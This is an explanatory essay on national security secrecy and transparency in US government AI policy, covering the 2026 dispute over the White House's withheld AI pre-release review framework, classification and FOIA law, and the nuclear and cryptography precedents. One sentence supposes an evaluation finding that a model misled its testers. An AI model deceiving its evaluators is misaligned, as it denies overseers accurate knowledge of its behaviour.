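# National security secrecy versus transparency and fairness in government AI policy

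## What governments keep secret about AI, and by what rules

On October 30, 2026, the White House withheld all 30 records it had found about how the US government reviews powerful AI models before their release, including the text of the review rules. A nonprofit group had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives a fuller account of the government's reasons.

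Governments have long kept military and intelligence matters secret. AI is hard to fit into that practice because private companies build the strongest models and sell access to them widely, and a model that edits spreadsheets may also be able to break into a power company's network. Officials therefore have some choice in how they describe an AI question. National security framing, which means presenting the question mainly as one of defense against foreign or criminal threats, changes who decides it and what they publish. For instance, under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

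The argument for secrecy starts from the fact that disclosure is irreversible. A rival state that obtains a stolen model, or a list of the software flaws the model can exploit, gets for almost nothing what an American company spent heavily to develop, and criminals can use the same material. If the United States leads China by only months, delaying China even briefly is worthwhile. Officials who have seen the intelligence can judge the danger, but outsiders often cannot, because showing them the evidence would cause the harm that secrecy is meant to prevent.

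Critics reply that outsiders cannot tell whether a secret protects the country or an official, because they cannot see whether it conceals a dangerous vulnerability, a failed safety test or a rule that favors one company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) adds that unaccountable control of such an important technology would probably reduce public trust in the government, and that open debate would help the United States keep its lead over China. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right backed the letter.

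### Seven kinds of information

Much of this argument goes wrong because "AI secrets" covers very different things. The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A copy works as well as the original, so anyone who obtains one can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Citizens would also learn almost nothing about how the government behaves from reading billions of numbers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memo directs agencies to protect frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. Some developers deliberately publish their weights as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so a government may also have to decide whether to stop them.

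Research methods, the know-how of training a model, are harder to keep secret. People take what they know with them, and a competent rival may discover the same idea independently. Secrecy delays rivals, perhaps for a long time, but it also keeps other researchers, including some who work on safety, from checking or improving the work.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Publishing a finding that a model broke into a particular brand of industrial controller is dangerous until somebody fixes the flaw, while publishing a finding that the model misled its testers is mostly useful, and the same document may contain both. Publishing the evaluation criteria, meaning the test questions and pass marks, carries different risks. Developers can train a model on the questions until its score means little, and adversaries can learn from a pass mark what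 the NSA is looking for. But if the pass mark is secret, companies cannot plan for it, and outsiders cannot check that competitors were held to the same one. Executive Order 14409 makes the benchmarking process classified but lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The rules themselves cover who submits a model, when, and who decides what happens next. Withholding them is harder to defend than withholding anything else on this list, because most of what they cover involves no technical detail. A defender could still argue that the rules reveal the government's methods, or that companies will not negotiate candidly in public. It is harder to judge whether the names of those who get early access should be secret. Executive Order 14409 provides for "trusted partners", organizations that receive a covered frontier model before its general release. Publishing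 their names might give attackers a list of targets, but withholding them can hide favoritism. Bot Mutiny reported that the government's stated reason for withholding the names was that they came from confidential customer lists.

Finally, governments keep some of their own uses of AI secret, from sorting visa applications to choosing military targets. Secrecy about how a surveillance system works makes it harder to evade, but people the system wrongly flags cannot contest a decision they never hear about. Many AI rules exempt "national security systems", a US legal category of government computer systems for intelligence, military and related work.

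### How information becomes classified

Classification is a formal government decision that releasing specified information would damage national security, so that only cleared people may see it. In the United States the rules come almost entirely from executive orders, as Lauren Harper described in September 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The main exception Harper names is nuclear weapons information, which falls under a 1954 statute. Harry Truman issued an early classification order in 1951, and most of his successors rewrote it. Barack Obama signed the current one, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. The Trump and Biden administrations retained it, according to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) still treated it as the governing order in December 2025.

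Only certain people may make something secret in the first place: the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates, and others who hold a written delegation. They must find that the information belongs to one of eight categories, that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and that they can identify or describe the damage. Two of the categories could take in a good deal of AI work, namely scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The level depends on the harm:

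| Level | Expected harm from unauthorized disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

Bot Mutiny quotes the October 2026 letter about the AI review rules as warning of "grave damage", a phrase that matches none of the three.

Information can also be classified only if it belongs to the US government, comes from work by or for it, or is under its control. This condition matters more for AI than it did for bombers or spy satellites. A training method that a company develops with its own money and staff ordinarily doesn't meet it, but an NSA test report on the same company's model does. Contractors, licensees and grantees who produce something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to an agency, which has 30 days to decide.

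Obama's order also prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify information, they must leave it unclassified.

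These rules are good, but their enforcement is weak. The instruction about doubt creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The order encourages officials and contractors who already hold a secret to challenge its classification status, but a person who has never seen the secret is in no position to do so. Any US person can request declassification under some procedures, but the Congressional Research Service explains that the agency that produced the secret makes the final decision.

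The volume of classification decisions makes checking even harder. Anyone who summarizes or copies classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, which is called "derivative" classification. Harper reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide counts. The oversight office stopped reporting these counts because the agency data behind them was so poor.

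Secrets are supposed to expire after ten years by default, but officials may extend this to 25 years for sensitive material. A few subjects, such as human sources, have longer terms. Ten years is a long time in AI. In 2016, nobody had yet published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

### What a FOIA request can reach

FOIA works from the opposite presumption, that records are public unless the government can show otherwise. An agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a request. Four of the nine exemptions matter most for AI, and the October letter relied on all of them:

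- Exemption 1 protects records that officials have properly classified under an executive order; it is not enough that they could have classified them.
- Exemption 3 protects records that another statute keeps confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the government applied it to the names of the trusted partners.
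- Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice, such as an early draft of the executive order on AI security.

A requester who sues has strong rights on paper. Under *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, the judge decides the matter afresh, may read the disputed records in private, and must put the burden of proof on the agency. Congress insisted on this for classified records in particular. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1973 that judges could not question a classification made under proper procedures, and Congress amended the law the next year, largely in response, according to an older edition of the Department of Justice's guide.

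In practice, judges seldom read the records. They rely on a sworn declaration from the agency and on a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and names the exemption claimed for it. Sometimes they get less, because an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist. Courts generally accept a declaration if it is reasonably specific and its reasoning is "logical" or "plausible". They accept that any forecast of harm is partly speculation.

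*Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) examined 106 rulings on Exemption 1 from the decade after Obama's order and scored the government's declarations from 0 to 3 without looking at who had won. Courts upheld the secrecy in 16 of the 21 cases where the declaration was clearly inadequate, little more than boilerplate, and in 35 of the 41 where it was clearly adequate. They ordered an outright reversal in five of the 106. The groups are small and the scoring involves judgment, so the study cannot show that the quality of a declaration makes no difference, nor does it show whether the withheld records deserved protection. But the law puts the burden on the government, and the 16 rulings that upheld secrecy on clearly inadequate declarations are hard to reconcile with that.

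An older case shows that closer review can lead an agency to release records it had withheld. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Seven years into the resulting lawsuit, a court-appointed expert reviewed a sample of the withheld papers, and the Defense Department then released a number of them, including one that contained the text of an Associated Press news story.

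### Restriction without classification

A government that cannot classify something, or would rather not, can use other tools such as export controls, which legally restrict sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. These controls do not require the government to own the information, so they can cover a private company's model weights, which classification usually cannot. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the new treatment of frontier models with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international system for controlling exports of technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and avionics.

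Nondisclosure agreements bind only the people who accept them. Executive Order 14409 attaches nondisclosure requirements to the government's early access to a model. These requirements protect the developer's trade secrets and can also keep the testers' findings from the public. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

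The simplest way for a government to keep a document secret is not to publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that when the review framework met its August 1 deadline, the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Withholding a document this way requires no classification stamp or signature, but once someone files a FOIA request, the agency needs an exemption to keep withholding it.

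FOIA requires agencies to publish their generally applicable rules and policies without waiting for a request, and it bars them from penalizing anyone under a rule they should have published but did not. This protection does not cover anyone who has "actual and timely notice" of the terms, so a company that has seen a rule in private may have to comply with it even if its customers and competitors don't know about it. It is debatable whether a framework that companies join voluntarily counts as such a rule.

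### Transparent to whom, fair to whom

What transparency achieves depends on who receives the information. The public can use it to vote and choose products. Legislators can change the law or withhold money, and some of them may read classified reports that voters may not. A court can order an agency to act. Outside experts can spot a badly designed test, which a senator in a closed briefing probably will not. Allied governments can share results that neither country's citizens see. Informing one of these audiences does little for the rest. Semafor reported that the White House previewed its framework to a select group of technology companies, so the firms under review learned something about the rules before anyone with an independent interest in them did.

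Fairness also has two meanings here. One is that the AI a government uses treats people equally. A border agency's face-matching system, for example, would be unfair in this sense if it made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The other is that the government's AI rules treat companies and users even-handedly. Secrecy makes both hard to check. Judging the first depends largely on error rates for different groups, while judging the second requires the rules, the decisions and the names of those who got access.

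The lawsuit behind the October refusal is about whether the government is even-handed. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products and which customers get them. It also accuses the administration of having played companies off against one another before. The group asked for the framework, the terms on which companies join a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme, but this information would not show how the government's own AI treats people.

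## Nuclear research as the model for classifying AI research

People who want the government to classify AI research tend to start with the Atomic Energy Act and the physicists who kept a dangerous discovery from Nazi Germany. Ordinary classification rarely covers what an AI company discovers with its own money. Under the Act, however, a bomb design is secret as soon as it exists, even if a physicist works it out at home without government money.

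### Physicists censor their own journals

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw a need for nuclear secrecy before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only among laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists found the idea alien, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

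The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 made the question urgent. If a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons, and those neutrons split more nuclei, the result might be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" but reluctantly agreed in March 1939 to delay publication. Leading American and British physicists were soon willing to join, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Its members doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and they feared losing money for nuclear power research if others published first. They had also learned of an American news release that seemed to give away the most important facts. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, Henry Smyth attributes the refusal to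 a letter in an American journal, submitted before all the Americans had joined. In both accounts, a single American publication helped prevent the agreement.

On April 22, 1939, French physicists published their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Weart credits their results with setting off government-backed research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This is the episode's best evidence that publication can speed up a rival.

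Szilard tried again in February 1940. He asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. That spring Fermi and Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would help determine whether a reactor could use graphite. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the number secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him too. Szilard also stopped a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton, who had predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element capable of fission, now known as plutonium.

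In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward plutonium without noticing its connection to fission. Amid the protests that followed, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed to journal editors that a committee of physicists review fission papers before publication. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a small group. It promised authors eventual publication, with the original date, so that they would not lose credit. Szilard had proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications.

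Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without government involvement. Szilard had raised the matter with an official uranium committee in April, and an admiral had told him that the scientists could censor themselves. The censorship that advocates of classification cite as a success was therefore voluntary, and it raised none of the constitutional problems that a law would.

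### The graphite measurement

The best-known claim for this censorship concerns the carbon number. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was available by the ton, while heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, was extremely scarce. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German program turned to heavy water and never got enough. Weart wrote that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi's number had been public. *Governing AI R&D* (Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, repeats the story in a footnote, quoting a history of classification from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

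Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and redid the calculations. Bothe had inferred absorption from how far neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite, using this formula:

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here σₐ measures how readily an atom absorbs a neutron, σₛ measures how readily it deflects one, N is the density of atoms and L is the distance the neutrons spread. Bothe found L to be about 36 centimeters. But physicists in both countries took σₛ from the same inaccurate American measurement of 1935, which was about a fifth too low, so their figures for absorption came out too high. The corrected figures, in millibarns (the unit for σₐ), still put the German graphite well behind the American:

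| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, expressed as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | None |
| Graphite developed for the first US reactor, 1942 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Speer Carbon graphite, 1942 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Bothe's graphite was poor because it contained boron. A boron atom absorbs neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so a few parts per million matter. Bothe mistakenly blamed the carbon. He had burned a sample and tested the ash for impurities, unaware that much of the boron escaped during burning. Fermi ran the same experiment within two weeks of Bothe and could not explain his result either.

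The Germans could find the mistake about graphite without Fermi's secret measurement. Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that carbon's neutron absorption cross-section would be about 3 millibarns, which is close to the modern figure, and in April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the Siemens graphite. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but rejected graphite anyway because it considered purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce. The purest graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Germany's imports of petroleum coke from the United States had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement, and coke of every kind was scarce because the steel mills needed it.

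American manufacturers also said they could not control boron, and Szilard and Fermi seriously considered other moderators. But in the winter of 1941–42, physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania and found it using unusually pure coke from a nearby oil company. The government then commandeered the largest graphite manufacturer's production. Park and colleagues think Fermi's withheld number was close to the true value almost certainly because of errors in the design of the experiment. When the American project repeated the measurement in 1942, its result was less accurate.

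Secrecy may well have denied Germany a useful clue. Fermi's measurement, if published, would have supported Heisenberg's prediction a year before Hanle found the boron, and the army might then have looked harder for pure carbon while it still expected a short war. But there is little evidence that secrecy kept Germany from building a reactor, because the Germans would still have lacked the coke they needed.

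### Silence, spies and safety

Secrecy can reveal information. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own. Later, while serving in the air force, he noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building a bomb. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he wrote about this in 1941 and 1942 to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, the government's science chief Sergei Kaftanov, and Stalin. Kaftanov later said the letters were one of the essential reasons for the Soviet bomb program.

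Flerov's letter to Stalin may have mattered little. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that nobody knows whether Stalin saw it. Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American work shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. According to an archive's summary of a wartime letter by Kurchatov, scientists and intelligence reports together prodded Stalin to start a small program in late 1942 and early 1943. Flerov was right, but Moscow would probably have found out without him. It would also be harder to infer secret work from silence at AI companies, which already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. A sudden silence from university researchers would be easier to notice.

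In October 1944, Boris Merkulov, the head of Soviet state security, wrote that "important data" on American nuclear work had arrived in 1942 and 1943 (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviets much more. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, drew on the design of the American plutonium bomb. Classification did not stop Fuchs, who had permission to see the secrets he stole.

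Fuchs also gave the Soviet Union early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, but those ideas were wrong. David Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that Soviet physicists worked on them in vain until early 1954. They then found a workable principle, about three years after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found it in the United States. Fuchs had given them a central part of that principle, but neither side understood its importance at the time. The three-year lead was valuable in the arms race, but it is a rough upper limit on the delay that secrecy caused, since the Soviet scientists probably lost some of that time working on the wrong ideas Fuchs had given them.

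Secrecy also endangered the people who worked under it. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium for the bomb, but the Army restricted information about how the bomb worked to Los Alamos. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalls that the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. Segrè asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would. The Army had calculated that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb, but it did not know that water slows neutrons, which allows a far smaller amount in solution to start a reaction that kills everyone nearby.

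Oppenheimer sent Feynman to fix the problem. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, with many boxes stacked on both sides of a wall between two rooms. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules they did not understand. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed, and the engineers then redesigned the plant.

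Feynman also tells of a group of young technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months, but after he got permission to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine in three months. Being told may not account for all of the improvement, because the group also learned to run several problems at once. Both stories are reminiscences told decades later, with Feynman as the hero, but the mechanism in the Oak Ridge case, where no one both knew the physics and could see the boxes, is believable.

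Both problems could have been solved without telling the public anything. The failure was in compartmentalization, the practice of telling even cleared people only what they need for their own job. A secrecy regime for AI could avoid the same failure by sharing accident reports and test failures among cleared staff at different laboratories. Officials would have to plan for this sharing, because security offices tend to restrict information. When Segrè's question alarmed the workers at Oak Ridge, the Army's first reaction was that nobody should have told them anything.

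### Secret from birth

After the war, Congress turned these emergency practices into permanent law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear weapons work from the Army to a civilian commission and created a category of secret information called "restricted data". The 1954 version of the act defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy.

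Information that fits the definition of restricted data is secret from the moment it is created, even if a university professor produced it, and it stays secret until the government removes it from the category. Under the ordinary rules, by contrast, information is open unless an official decides to classify it.

Congress loosened the system in 1954 because it wanted a nuclear power industry. Companies could now receive restricted data, and officials could declassify information that posed no "undue risk" to national security. The 1954 act also states that the free exchange of ideas and criticism is essential to scientific progress. The Department of Energy publishes a list of declassification decisions since 1946, so a public record is possible even when secrecy is automatic.

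Courts have rarely tested the idea, because prosecutors avoid trials that might reveal more secrets and often charge leakers of nuclear data under the Espionage Act instead. The one case that squarely raised the question began in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland, who had no security clearance. The government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop publication, and the judge agreed, reasoning that the right to free speech means little without the right to life. The government dropped the case during the appeal, after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information.

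Both sides can cite the episode. A court relied on the born-secret rule to block a magazine article, which shows that a judge may do so if the danger looks great enough. But the order does not bind other courts, no higher court reviewed it, and it kept the information out of print for only about six months.

### Free speech and AI research

Mark and Scher examine whether Congress could do the same for AI. They call classifying AI research a sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their doubts about whether classification would be legal therefore deserve more weight than an opponent's would.

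Mark and Scher begin by asking whether AI research counts as speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Academic research almost certainly does, and commercial research probably does too, though perhaps with weaker protection. Training algorithms are likely to qualify because people write them, read them and argue about them. Model weights are a harder case because a model may have trillions of them, nobody discusses them one by one, and they instruct a machine rather than inform a reader. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The appeals court in *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s cryptography case, did not extend protection to object code. The Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech, so this analysis is a prediction.

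A rule that stopped researchers from publishing would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which US courts presume unconstitutional. Mark and Scher call it a "classic" prior restraint, the kind that courts treat most harshly. The leading precedent is the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The newspaper was not bound by the classification, so the government had to ask the courts for an order, which the Supreme Court refused. Mark and Scher take from the case the test of whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people, wording that comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart.

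The test would be hard to meet for AI research. A paper on a more efficient training method causes no direct harm, because someone must still build a model with it and someone must then misuse the model or lose control of it. The harm may be years away, and the government would have to show that it would surely follow from that paper. In 1979 the government could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Writing in September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers and thought courts might have to rule before there was one. The government would find it easier to suppress a paper with working instructions for a specific attack than one describing a general advance, although the general advance might matter more in the end.

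Controls on releasing models are easier to defend legally. A licensing system is an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts may accept if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Courts have also accepted more speculative harms in national security cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations, without proof that either organization was about to attack the United States. American law may therefore give the government more power over weights than over ideas, and the practical case for secrecy is also strongest for weights.

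Mark and Scher conclude that even if the courts allowed the government to suppress AI research, Congress would have to authorize it first. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power plant emissions in 2022, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. No existing law gives any agency that authority over AI research. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to secure supplies for defense. Using it to suppress research would invite a lawsuit.

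Congress would also have to decide how much of the normal rulemaking process to keep. A significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days or more in public comment, and up to 90 more days in a second review. Mark and Scher consider this too slow for AI and want Congress to grant exemptions. Rules on military or foreign affairs functions can already skip public comment, so framing AI rules as a national security matter would by itself speed them up. But public comment is often outsiders' only chance to object to a rule before it binds them. If the research is also secret, they cannot later judge whether the rule was sensible.

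### Where the comparison breaks down

AI research most resembles nuclear research in 1940 at the frontier, where a few people may learn something dangerous before anyone else and could agree to keep it quiet. Breit's committee is a better model for such an agreement than the Atomic Energy Act, because it covered a narrow subject, was run by experts in the field, and released papers that turned out to be harmless. But it depended on a war that had persuaded nearly everyone involved that secrecy was necessary. Competing companies have less reason to trust one another, and Joliot's objection that somebody else will publish first and take the credit and the funding applies to them at least as strongly.

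The plainest difference between nuclear and AI research is who owns it. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the government controlled almost all American work on nuclear weapons, so automatic secrecy mostly restricted its own employees and contractors. Under a born-secret law for AI, employees of private companies, many of them foreign citizens, would need government permission to read their own company's research. Officials would also decide which firms could see restricted work, and firms without access would fall behind their competitors. An AI Manhattan Project, which some have called for, would avoid some of these problems by bringing the research under government direction.

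Copying is much easier in AI than in nuclear weapons. After receiving Fuchs's documents, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which took until 1949. Stolen model weights are already the finished product, so protecting them is more valuable than protecting a bomb design was, and a single failure does more damage. Algorithms are closer to the physics of the 1930s, since a person can carry the main idea in their head.

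Rivals can also rediscover ideas. Soviet physicists, working in isolation and starting from a false lead, needed about three years to find the principle of the hydrogen bomb. AI researchers in many countries study similar problems with similar tools, and they can test a new method far more easily than anyone could test a hydrogen bomb. Secrecy would probably delay rivals less in AI, perhaps by months for many methods, though nobody has measured this well.

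The nuclear system always depended on scarce materials as well as secrecy. Much of the basic physics was public by 1940, but the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium held countries back, just as the shortage of pure coke held back German graphite. The only equivalent in AI is advanced chips. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material, and the comparison works for the largest training runs, which need enormous numbers of chips. But chips are ordinary commercial goods that customers can rent from another country, and running a model takes far fewer of them than training one.

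Chips also become a weaker barrier as algorithms improve. Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, but better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Mark and Scher expect that AI development may eventually move to less specialized hardware, and note that some of it can already be done on personal computers. A government that relied on controlling chips to limit the spread of AI would therefore have a growing reason to suppress research that reduces the need for them. That research consists largely of algorithms, which Mark and Scher think the First Amendment is likely to protect.

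## Cryptography: research the US government tried to restrict

The US government has previously tried to keep encryption algorithms out of print, and critics of secrecy cite that attempt more than any other case. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little civilian competition until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography".

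Before then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand, for instance by courier. Diffie and Hellman found a way to agree on a key in public. Both people use the same large prime number p and a second number g, which anyone may know. One picks a secret number a and sends the other the remainder of gᵃ divided by p. The other picks a secret number b and does the same with gᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and divides by p again. Both get the same remainder, which serves as the key. An eavesdropper who has p, g and both messages would still need to work out a or b, which appeared to take impossibly long for large numbers.

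Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had already found the method and kept it secret. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history center, dates their work to 1973, so the public got the idea about three years late. GCHQ did not claim credit until 1997.

### Threats, then a voluntary review

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers on encryption and was about to hold a symposium on the subject. Meyer warned that publishing such research could break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

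Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but he told Hellman that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman presented his two graduate students' papers for them because a long court case would have been harder on a student than on a professor (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). The government took no action. Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. Developers may have a similar difficulty with the classified cyber benchmark of 2026.

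The Patent Office went further than Meyer. When George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee sought a patent on an encryption device, the office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order came with no justification, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap telephone scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

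Bobby Inman, who became NSA director in the month of Meyer's letter, wanted a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. An internal NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free trade from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control generally. Inman then appealed to the public. In a 1979 statement, quoted on a slide from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), he warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology would seriously damage signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications.

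The compromise came from a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators that included the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. Instead, authors could choose to send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The NSA would explain any objections as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, but nobody had to comply. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors.

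Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The NSA worried instead that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The arrangement lasted about a decade and, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied. It would be hard to copy for AI, whose researchers now post more than 100 papers on an ordinary weekday. Wallerstein noted that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a reviewing agency that knew the subject well.

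The NSA had more success influencing research funding and technical standards, where it did not have to persuade the public. It reviewed grant proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), and in 1980 it objected to two, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, arguing that publishing the results openly would harm national security. Both men eventually got their grants, but Adleman's required him to let the NSF review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication.

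The NSA also pressed IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that banks would use, from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key would have 256 times fewer to try than with 64 bits. In 1979 Inman called the charge that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs, citing documents declassified since, calls his statements misleading, if not incorrect. Outsiders had suspected for decades that the NSA had weakened the standard but could not prove it. According to a reader's comment on *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021), the NSA took from November 2009 to April 2021 to answer a FOIA request for one of its internal histories of the period.

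### The Corson panel and NSDD-189

The Defense Department and the NSF asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the wider problem of scientific leaks. Its panel, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of American technology, but that little of it had come from universities and open scientific communication. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel also concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

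Ronald Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Before awarding a grant, an agency must decide whether the work needs to be classified. If the agency does not classify it, the government may not restrict it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". That exception is wide because export control laws are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned early on that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

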